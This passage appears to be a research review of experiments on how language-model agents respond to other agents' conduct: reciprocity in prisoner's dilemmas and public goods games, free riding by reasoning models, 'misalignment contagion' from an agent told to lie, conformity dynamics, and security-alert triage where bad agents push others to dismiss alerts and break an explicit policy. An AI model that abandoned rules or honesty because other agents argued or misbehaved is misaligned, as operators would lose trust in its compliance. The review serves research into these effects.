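If one of four contributors starts free riding, the first view predicts that the other three will keep contributing, and the second predicts that they will cut back. Researchers can test this by giving a model partners that behave well in some games and badly in others, then measuring how much the model's own conduct changes.

The early tests used models that developers have since replaced. Fontana and co-authors had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play against opponents of varying hostility. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of agents sharing a resource, a greedy newcomer joined a group. Later studies cover many more models.

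### After a partner cooperates or defects

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The games included a prisoner's dilemma in which players scored 3 points each if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator scored 5. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this and could see every earlier move. They played with other models or with simple programs, such as one that always defects and one, called tit-for-tat, that repeats the other player's last move.

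Affonso counted how often each model cooperated right after its partner had cooperated, and right after its partner had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 |
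| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

The first five models follow their partners closely. For comparison, the average person in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, which used a different game, gave about 0.43 tokens more for each extra token the others gave. The last four models hardly follow their partners, but only because they rarely cooperate with anyone. No model in the table keeps cooperating with a defector, although a developer who held the first view would hope it did. Affonso's example reply from Claude Opus 4.6 shows it cooperating just after its partner defected, but the model did this in fewer than one in 20 such rounds.

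These rates are less precise than they look, because Affonso ran the newest models only once in each combination of game and partner and pooled the rounds of ten games. Affonso sorts the responsive models into those that forgive and those that hold grudges, but models with similar rates can fall into different groups. GPT-4.1, which cooperated 1.5% of the time after a defection, counts as forgiving, while Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.8%, counts as a grudge-holder.

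Playing against tit-for-tat can also make a model seem to be reacting to its partner when the model defected first. Suppose a model stops cooperating in round six, unprompted by its partner. Tit-for-tat stops in round seven, and from round eight on the model seems to be defecting in response. Such cases could explain some of the difference between the two columns, but probably not most of it, because the models in CoopEval also defected at least 80% of the time against partners with a recent defection on their record.

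A curve this steep makes a model's conduct depend heavily on its company. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 kept to its two rates in every round and reacted only to its partner's last move. If its partner cooperates with probability x, it then cooperates in the next round with probability

0.045 + 0.883x.

Two copies of the model that both start by cooperating would still be cooperating 59% of the time in round ten. If the same model were paired with GPT-5 Nano, its cooperation rate would drop below 7% in round two. The 59% is probably an underestimate, because the pooled figure of 92.8% includes rounds in which the partner had defected earlier and then resumed cooperating.

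### Reciprocity in a known last round

A known last round distinguishes selfish agents from conditional cooperators, because selfish agents defect in that round even against a cooperator. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of the time up to round nine, but never in round ten, the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

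The Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, as Affonso suggests, or they may only be reciprocating, which would be enough to produce the same figure. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate in 57% of last rounds if 59% of its partners had cooperated in the round before. Its cooperation may have declined over the ten rounds only because many of its partners were defecting. Under either explanation, Claude Opus 4.6 was not acting selfishly in the last round. The Gemini models apparently were, although the two kinds of model look much alike up to round nine.

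Smaller models also react to past conduct when they have nothing to gain by doing so. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave seven families of small open-weight models a single decision in a public goods game. The experiment showed or hid a record of earlier rounds, and told the model either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99% probability. In the last round, withholding earns more whatever the record contains. Showing the record still lowered contributions by 12 to 16 percentage points on average, though the effect varied widely between families. Because the records mixed good conduct with bad, the experiment does not show which part of the history the models reacted to.

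Training seems to make models more sensitive to this history. Liu and colleagues compared each model family at three stages: after it had only learned to predict text, after further training on example answers, and after training on preferences or rewards. Copies played 200 rounds with each other and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. Seeing 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. Training therefore seems to instil a stronger reaction to past rounds, though good conduct may well still belong to the model, as the first view holds. An operator who gives an agent a longer memory may get less cooperation from it.

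### Moral stakes

In most of these games, nothing tells the model that defecting is wrong. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) added moral stakes in a framework called MoralSim. It tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 in the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. Some versions had a neutral story. In others, the players were business partners who had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, or rival companies deciding whether to protect users' privacy or the environment. The other player was a program that always cooperated or always defected, and the instructions gave the model no goal.

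The published averages contain enough information to work out how each model treated each kind of partner. Let a be its cooperation rate with the cooperator and d its rate with the defector. Backmann and colleagues report the average cooperation rate, m = (a + d)/2, and how often the model's move matched its partner's previous move, o = (a + 1 − d)/2. It follows that

a = m + o − 1/2 and d = m − o + 1/2.

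The results are approximate, because the first round counts towards m but not towards o:

| Model | Neutral, partner cooperates | Neutral, partner defects | Moral, partner cooperates | Moral, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 39% | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 6% | 76% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 8% | 82% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 6% | 55% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 38% | 2% | 53% | 41% |
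| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 3% | 43% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 8% | 29% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 14% | 2% |

GPT-4o's behaviour is some of the best evidence for the first view. In the neutral story it almost never cooperated with a defector, but with moral stakes it did so 60% of the time, only 16 percentage points less often than with a cooperator. Moral stakes also made o3-mini and Llama 3.3 cooperate more and depend less on how their partner behaved. This is only weak evidence that Llama acted on principle, though, because its behaviour was erratic, and the experimental conditions, including the partner, predicted only about a quarter of the variation in it.

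Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, cooperated about 22 points more with both kinds of partner when there were moral stakes, so the gap in its cooperation between the two stayed at 52 points. Backmann and colleagues ran a regression to find what predicted each model's conduct, and the partner's behaviour was the most important factor for Claude. An operator who expects an agent to honour a contract because it is right to do so would find this model unreliable when its partner breaks the contract. Even with a partner that always did the right thing, none of the nine models came close to doing so every time.

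### Groups of agents

An agent in a group can face any mixture of good and bad conduct, so there are more than two conditions in which to measure its response. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the people. In one version, 625 agents each had four neighbours and played a prisoner's dilemma with all of them. When two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7. An agent that defected against a cooperator earned 10, and agents earned nothing otherwise. The instructions called the two actions green and brown so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

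The researchers tried nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates, and chose Llama 4 for closer study because its overall rate, 29%, was nearest to people's 37%. Llama 4's cooperation depended on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, often more strongly than people's did. With these payoffs, an agent gains 3 by defecting against each cooperating neighbour and nothing by defecting against the others. An agent that cooperates more when more of its neighbours do is therefore acting against its immediate incentive.

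The curve did not always rise. In the network where each agent had four neighbours, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. An agent exploiting cooperative neighbours would behave this way, but the choices alone do not show why the model made them. These curves may also not be typical of language models, because they come from the model that most resembled people overall.

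Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random, to imitate people who play without a plan. This brought some of the results closer to the human data. Random agents cooperate half of the time, more often than the Llama 4 agents they replaced, so the change made the average neighbour more cooperative. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether less cooperative neighbours lower cooperation.

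### Partners that give nothing, and partners that give everything

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a group has to prevent a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them in each of ten rounds. If the group collects at least 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a probability that the researchers varied. A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round.

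The title refers to adaptation in general, but it describes the models' response to risk better than their response to their partners. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed about a fair share whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone. Two of the models almost stopped doing this when told that only their own payoff mattered, so they had probably been contributing a fair share by default.

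Partners made a much larger difference. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model beside five programs that always gave the same amount, the type of program accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions. The level of risk, including its interaction with the type of program, accounted for at most 5%. The average totals, out of 40 units, were:

| Model | Partners give nothing | Among copies | Partners give the maximum |
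|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

Three of the models gave most when the others gave a moderate amount, like the people in the Zurich experiments whose tables were hump-shaped. A simple rule that ignores the partners' generosity can produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose an agent gives 2 units a round until it can no longer affect whether the group reaches its target of 120. With generous partners, the group reaches 120 in the sixth round, so the agent stops after giving 12. With partners that give nothing, the group has only 12 units after six rounds and would reach only 108 even if all six players gave the maximum from then on, so the agent again stops at 12. With partners that give a fair share, it gives 20.

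Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's totals of 13.8, 20.0 and 10.9 are close to this. Its contributions depend on its partners, but it isn't following their example. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave clearly less than 12 with free riders, so they seem to have cut back early. GPT-5.6 Luna cut back even more with generous partners, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. It did the same with other models, giving only 10.5 units alongside five Grok 4.20 agents, which tend to contribute more than needed.

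Qwen3-235B contributed the most when grouped with free riders, including 12 units after the group could no longer reach its target. The prompts did not show the running total, so it may have miscalculated, and this is not good evidence of a firm disposition to contribute. The shape of these curves also depends on the game. In a public goods game without a target, each extra token always benefits the group, so an agent with generous partners cannot justify giving less on the grounds that the group already has enough.

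### Reasoning models that free ride

A model can also free ride without learning it from anyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game in groups of seven. Each agent received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

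Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did worst. OpenAI's o1-mini free rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while the four ordinary models never free rode. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Its contributions eventually fell to zero.

All seven agents in a group apparently ran on the same model, so this study shows how models behave among copies of themselves, not how they respond to free riders. The decline could mean that o1-mini agents imperfectly matched each other's contributions, or that each independently worked out that free riding would earn it more.

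Reasoning doesn't always lead models to free ride. At its medium setting, o3-mini never free rode and gave about 11 tokens a round. The figure for o1-preview comes from a single run. Affonso's comparison is cleaner because it tests the same two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. The early reasoning models may have free ridden because of something else in their training.

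A model that cooperates with copies of itself may cooperate much less in other games, as Llama 3.3 did. Among copies in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, it gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, more than any other model. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated. Guzman Piedrahita's game let agents reward each other and Affonso's mostly did not, so the difference may come more from the rules than from the partners.

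### Attitudes after playing with a malicious agent

Badly behaved agents might also change other models' attitudes. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, tested this with questionnaires. Three agents running on the same model played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of two related games, and exchanged short messages before each decision. In some groups, all three had the same instructions, beginning "You are a competitive game player". In mixed groups, only one agent had these instructions. The researchers told the second to compete but also to value honesty and other players' well-being, and the third to win by any means, lying if necessary.

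The agent with the standard instructions answered yes-or-no questions about its values before and after the game. A score of 1 on a trait means that every answer fitted the trait, and a score of 0 that none did. The scores for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, changed as follows:

| Model | Same instructions | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
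| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Llama's rise of 0.06 could be due to chance, so its change in the mixed group stands out. DeepSeek's score rose in both settings, and more in the mixed group. The other two models answered much the same whichever models they had been grouped with. The researchers ran more than 3,500 games, but only about 940 bear on this comparison. They used the rest to test ways to prevent the change.

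These results come from a questionnaire, so they do not show that Llama lied or defected more often. A model that has just read a liar's messages may only be continuing in the same tone. The mixed groups also contained both a benevolent agent and a malicious one, so they differed from the other groups in two ways.

The standard instructions probably contributed too, since they tell every agent to compete. When Chang and colleagues repeated the instructions at every turn in the mixed groups, Llama's score rose by 0.45 instead of 0.36, and DeepSeek's by 0.38 instead of 0.25. The other agents were the same, so the extra rise came from the reminders. Adding statements such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" reduced the change to 0.04 for Llama and −0.02 for DeepSeek. But the statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so part of this reduction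 may be due to models agreeing with what they had just read.

### Do copies recognise each other?

A model could respond to who its partner is, as well as to what its partner does. If copies of a model cooperate because they recognise each other, they would cooperate less with other models, even if those models behaved just as well.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how the description of a partner affects a model's play. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, in a public goods game of 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points a round, and every point put in the pool gave each player 0.8 points. The instructions described the partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself.

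Even a selfish agent could have a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. If the two always make the same choice, they earn 16 points each by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. In the first experiment, telling models that their partner was a copy raised contributions by 2 to 3 points when both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, which fits this reasoning. But it lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both were instructed to put the common good first, and changed them by at most half a point when they had no instructions beyond the rules.

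In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who they were playing and no longer asked for their reasons. The large increase among selfish pairs disappeared, and for two of the models it became a small decrease. In a third experiment, four actual copies of a model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions now gave more, by up to about 2.5 points, when told it was playing copies, while GPT-4o showed no clear difference.

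So a name can affect cooperation, but its effect depends on the instructions and the set-up. It cannot explain most of the cooperation in tests where nobody tells the models that they are playing copies. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 99% to 100% of first rounds even though its partners were all simple programs.

Agents that exchange messages could still identify a copy by its style, as Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier did. Long and Teplica's models saw only numbers, so their experiments don't test this. A developer could test it with a program that makes the same moves as a copy but sends messages in another model's style. If cooperation fell, the change in style would be the cause, because the moves would be the same.

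### Which models follow, and how closely

The Claude models follow their partners' conduct most consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate was 52 percentage points higher with a cooperating partner than with a defecting one in MoralSim's moral stories, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 88 points higher in Affonso's games. The games were too different to show that newer Claude versions follow more closely. The Gemini 3 models follow almost as closely until the last round. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini hardly follow their partners because they hardly cooperate. When GPT-4o had a moral reason to cooperate, it was one of the few models that cooperated often and changed fairly little in response to its partner's conduct.

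For the most cooperative of the recent models, the evidence favours the second view. A test among copies is also most misleading for these models, because copies that start by cooperating give each other little reason to stop. However, a curve measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50% to under 2% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Language may matter too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran their games in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes affected a model's strategy as much as the choice of model did.

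Most of this evidence concerns payoffs in games. MoralSim's contract comes closest to a rule an agent might have to follow in real work, but it involves a single partner and models from 2024 and early 2025. These studies largely do not measure how steeply current models' honesty falls when other agents lie, or how steeply their obedience to an explicit ban falls when other agents break it.

How models behave in groups that mix cooperators and defectors is also uncertain, because most of the experiments compare a partner that cooperates with one that defects. In groups of four, two models could each contribute 90% of the time beside three contributors and never beside three free riders, yet respond differently to mixed groups. The first model's rate might fall by 30 percentage points for each contributor replaced by a free rider, while the second's stays at 90% with one free rider and drops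 to zero with two. Tests at the two extremes would give the same results for both models and miss their different responses to a single free rider.

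## Do a few badly behaving agents shift the rest, and does the shift last?

If models follow their partners, a few badly behaving agents can affect many others they never meet, because each agent that copies them becomes an example for its next partner. The influence may fade as it passes from agent to agent, or grow until most of the population has changed. It may also end when the bad agents leave, or continue without them. IBM's questionnaires showed that a malicious partner can change how some models describe their values, but a single questionnaire after a game can't establish whether the change lasts.

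The experiments that follow whole populations over time mostly test conventions, opinions and borderline judgments, which differ greatly from serious wrongdoing. In each population, the agents applying pressure always make the same choice, and all the others run on the same model.

### Overturning a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used a two-letter version of the naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The instructions did not mention a wider group, and agents remembered only their last three or five encounters.

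The researchers started with populations in full agreement on one letter, then had some agents use the other letter every time. They looked for the smallest number that converted everyone else:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the stronger name | Needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
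| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The stronger name is the one a population settles on more often when it starts with no history. Claude's 21% is close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found among people, but the other results range from no committed agents to a clear majority. So a developer cannot use one share as a safety margin for all models, or even for all conventions on one model. Some of the spread may come from the method, since the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and the researchers ran that test only three times.

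Questioning a single agent would not reveal which name is stronger. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. The preference appears only once agents have a history, and its effect adds up over many encounters. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match both times went back to M in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q in only 45%.

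Flint Ashery and colleagues tested populations in which every agent remembered only one letter and none was committed to the other, though they did not test removing committed agents after a shift. Every population kept its letter except the Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter, which immediately switched to the stronger one. Most of the shifts in the table would therefore probably last after the committed agents left, but a Llama 3.1 population that ten committed agents had forced onto its weaker letter would switch back.

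### Small groups and large ones

Tests usually involve a handful of agents, while a deployed population may have thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how group size affects the naming game when there are no committed agents. For each of four models, they recorded the probability of choosing each of two words after every possible five-encounter history. They could then simulate thousands of agents without running the model each time.

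Larger populations were more predictable. With one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the same one of the two words in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. In a small group, early luck can decide the outcome. If each agent starts by choosing at random, the share choosing a given word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points among 10 agents, but by only 1.6 among 1,000. In the larger group, even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their histories can therefore decide the result.

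Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one their members favoured at first. With one word pair, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A test with five agents would have missed this reversal. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean only that the group departs from its members' initial preferences, which they explicitly distinguish from departing from human values. Settling on one of two equally good words harms nobody, so the study is evidence about how groups work, not about bad behavior.

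The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on group size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that this share can vary a lot between runs in small groups. As the population grows, the share may rise or fall, depending on the model and the two conventions, until it settles at a stable value. A test with a dozen agents could therefore make a population look safer or more fragile than it will be at full size.

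### Conformity against bias

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* and just asked agents which of two opinions they supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs. In the main experiments, each population had 50 copies of one model. At each step, a random agent saw a list of what the other 49 currently supported and gave its own choice. It had no memory and wasn't shown its own previous opinion.

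Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B, so that m is 1 when everyone supports A and −1 when everyone supports B. For almost all models and topics, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. The number h measures the model's bias toward one side. With h = 0.2, an agent responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to a 60–40 majority for A.

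A strong enough majority can keep a population on the opinion that its members disfavour. De Marzo and colleagues worked out when this can happen:

1. An agent that chooses A with probability P(m) pulls the balance towards 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). On average, the population stays where it is if m = tanh(β(m + h)).
2. If β is 1 or less, only one value of m satisfies this equation, and it lies on the side of the bias. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, there are three such values. The outer two are stable, one on each side, and the middle one is the dividing line between them.
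3. As the bias grows, the dividing line moves towards the stable value on the disfavoured side, until the two meet and disappear. At that point the curve tanh(β(m + h)) has a slope of exactly 1. Its slope where it equals m is β(1 − m²), so m² = 1 − 1/β.
4. Putting this value of m back into the equation gives the largest bias that a majority can hold down:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

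where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. An agent with a bias this large would choose its preferred opinion 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. So copies that lean almost three to one towards A can stay with B if about 85% of them already support B.

More than 60% of the topics for Gemma 3 27B fell inside this boundary, as did about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers checked the boundary by starting populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured opinion. Populations inside the boundary mostly kept that opinion, while those outside it returned to their preferred one.

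### Stubborn agents that come and go

De Marzo and colleagues also added committed agents, which they call stubborn, and later removed them. On whether gender self-identification or biological sex should count, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 regular ones to the other side, and the regular agents stayed there after the stubborn ones were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the 50 regular agents went back to supporting renewables after the stubborn ones were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

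The population keeps the new opinion after the stubborn agents leave because each agent reads the current list of opinions, which still shows a majority for it. This effect, called hysteresis, does not require any agent to remember the past. When the researchers slowly raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents, the population switched opinion at a different number on the way up than on the way down. On average, these numbers were close to the theoretical predictions.

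The theory can also show how a model's bias affects damage and repair. For β = 2 and 50 regular agents that start on A, solving the published equations gives these approximate numbers, which ignore chance:

| Bias towards A (h) | Chooses A at an even split | Stubborn B agents needed to tip the rest | After they leave | Stubborn A agents needed to restore A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | Stays on B | 10 |
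| 0.1 | 60% | 15 | Stays on B | 6 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 20 | Stays on B | 3 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 27 | Returns to A | 0 |

When the population has a stronger preference for A, it takes more agents to push it to B and fewer to bring it back. At h = 0.2, pushing it to B took 20 agents, but an operator could restore it to A with three steadfast agents. Removing the 20 without adding the three would leave the population on B.

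Both published examples used large groups of stubborn agents. The 35 in one made up 41% of the enlarged population, and the 225 in the other made up 82%. De Marzo and colleagues report that less than 10% was enough in some cases. They also point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them, so a small group that posts far more than the rest could have as much influence as a large one.

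It is doubtful how far these results apply to good conduct. The agents had to give only an opinion, and the only information they received was a list of other agents' opinions. A model might reasonably take this as an invitation to agree. Five wordings of the instructions all produced the same S-shaped curve, but some changed β and h enough to move a topic across the boundary. De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose if opinions started evenly split. By that definition, a population can be misaligned about pizza and pasta, even though an agent breaks no rule by changing its mind about food.

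The results for larger models and larger populations are more worrying. In three model families, the larger model usually conformed more than the smaller one, although the difference was large in only one family. As populations grew from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose, and bias tended to weaken. Higher conformity and weaker bias both make a lasting shift easier.

### Twelve agents sorting security alerts

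Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, gave agents a task closer to real work and found that the population recovered. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly judged the same security alert in random pairs, choosing whether to escalate it to a human or dismiss it. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. As in the naming game, the instructions rewarded matching the partner's choice. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

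Two of the alerts were borderline, each describing a data transfer that looked like a routine backup. In the first, a minor log entry was missing, and in the second, the entry had arrived late but matched the records. Agents judging alone dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34% of the time, and this gap almost vanished when the instructions listed the two options in the opposite order. In peaceful populations, agents dismissed the first about 26% of the time and the second about 54% of the time.

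So interaction changed the agents' conduct considerably before any bad agent arrived. The change was arguably an improvement, since the populations were more willing to dismiss the alert that came with more complete evidence than the other alert, while single agents leaned slightly the other way. But someone who had tested only single agents would have expected the two populations to behave alike.

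### Forecasting the effect of bad agents

Although single agents were a poor guide, peaceful populations were a good one. Magistrali and Shani used their logs to forecast how the honest agents would respond to pressure on the second alert:

1. From twelve peaceful runs, they calculated how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert when its five remembered partners had dismissed it zero, one, two, three, four or five times.
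2. Suppose honest agents dismiss the alert at a rate m, and k of the 12 agents always dismiss it. The share of dismissals that an agent encounters is then about (k + (12 − k)m)/12.
3. This share determines how likely each number of remembered dismissals is. Averaging the probabilities from the first step accordingly gives the rate at which honest agents would respond.
4. The forecast is the value of m for which this response is again m.

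If four agents always dismiss the alert and the other eight do so 65% of the time, for example, about 77% of the choices that an agent encounters are dismissals. The calculation shows that agents who see this many dismissals will themselves dismiss the alert about 65% of the time, so the rate sustains itself. The researchers recorded their forecasts before running the populations they applied to:

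| Agents that always dismiss | Forecast for the others | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 of 12 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 of 12 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three errors are below 0.8 percentage points. The researchers had set 5 points as the limit for success, which is generous, because a constant guess of 65% would have passed. The forecasts were still much better than that guess, which would have been off by 2.9 points on average. The researchers had seen earlier runs with one, three and six bad agents when they chose this kind of model, but they did not fit it to the data from those attacks.

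The method's forecasts were less accurate elsewhere. In populations of 24 and 48 agents under pressure, they were about 3 points too high. For the alert with the missing log entry, they were 12 to 15 points too low. Six bad agents pushed dismissals of that alert to 58% after five rounds and 60% after thirty, compared with forecasts of 43% and 48%. Errors of that size in this direction would falsely reassure an operator.

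The forecasts also concern averages, and a population can behave much worse than its average for a while. Magistrali and Shani counted a population as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents were dismissing the alert at the end of three rounds in a row. An alarm based on greater swings in behaviour preceded only one of 18 captures.

### After the bad agents leave

To test recovery, the researchers applied pressure with six bad agents for either 5 or 30 rounds, then replaced them with honest ones. Eight populations received each treatment. Thirty rounds after the replacement, both groups dismissed the second alert about as often as they had before the pressure began. The average rate was 52.9% both times in the 5-round group, and 54.3% before and 53.1% after in the 30-round group.

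Individual populations were less consistent. In each group, only five of the eight ended within 5 points of their own starting rate. In another test, the researchers waited until each of four populations was captured, then removed its six bad agents without replacing them. All four left the captured state within nine rounds but returned to it for a time about 50 rounds later.

The bad agents may have had little to do with these relapses. Each population had only six agents left, and it counted as captured if five of them dismissed the alert. In a separate experiment that tracked six agents under similar conditions, three of six populations with no bad agents reached the same threshold within 60 rounds. When agents dismiss a borderline alert about half the time anyway, a small group will sometimes reach that threshold by chance.

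Magistrali and Shani also tested whether letting honest agents see one another's reasons would defend against three bad agents that argued for dismissal. On the first alert, the dismissal rate was 41% when honest agents' reasons were visible and 47% when they were hidden. The defence looks more effective if measured by the change from the peaceful rounds, because dismissals fell by 2 points with visible reasons and rose by 21 with hidden ones. But visible reasons had already raised dismissals from 26% to 43% in the peaceful rounds.

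A better-controlled experiment on the second alert compared each population with an identical copy that faced no bad agents. It also included a condition that replaced the reasons with random words:

| What agents saw of each other's reasons | Dismissals without bad agents | Dismissals with six bad agents | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 |
| The real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 |
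| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 |

Real reasons made agents less responsive to pressure but more likely to dismiss the alert even without it. If dismissing the alert were a mistake, the population with random words would have made the fewest mistakes, even with six bad agents in it, and measuring only the increase in dismissals would have led to the wrong choice.

### An explicit rule

Neither borderline alert has a correct answer, so dismissing them more often is not clearly bad conduct. Magistrali and Shani therefore added an alert with an explicit policy that agents must keep it open if any required record is missing. One record was missing, so dismissing the alert broke the policy. A single agent dismissed it less than 0.2% of the time, and agents in a peaceful population dismissed it 1.08% of the time.

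Six of the twelve agents constantly dismissed the alert without comment, which had almost no effect on the other six. Those six broke the rule in 1.11% of their decisions, even though the instructions rewarded agents for matching each other. This is good evidence that conduct depends on the model, at least where a rule is clear. When the six bad agents also gave reasons for dismissing the alert, violations by the others rose to 4.9%.

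That rate is still low, but it is more than four times as high, and an operator with thousands of alerts would notice the difference. The forecast based on the peaceful logs missed the increase. It predicted about 1% because it counts how often other agents dismiss an alert and ignores what they say. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should not let another agent's arguments change how they read a higher rule. This experiment suggests that developers would need to test for that separately from resistance to bad examples. The result comes from four runs per condition with one small model.

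### Why some shifts last and others fade

De Marzo and colleagues found populations that stayed on a disfavoured opinion, while Magistrali and Shani found populations that recovered. The two results are compatible if the populations differed in the strength of feedback, which is how much agents change their own conduct when the conduct around them changes. For example, if dismissals by others rise by 10 points and an agent's own dismissals rise by 5 in response, the feedback is 0.5.

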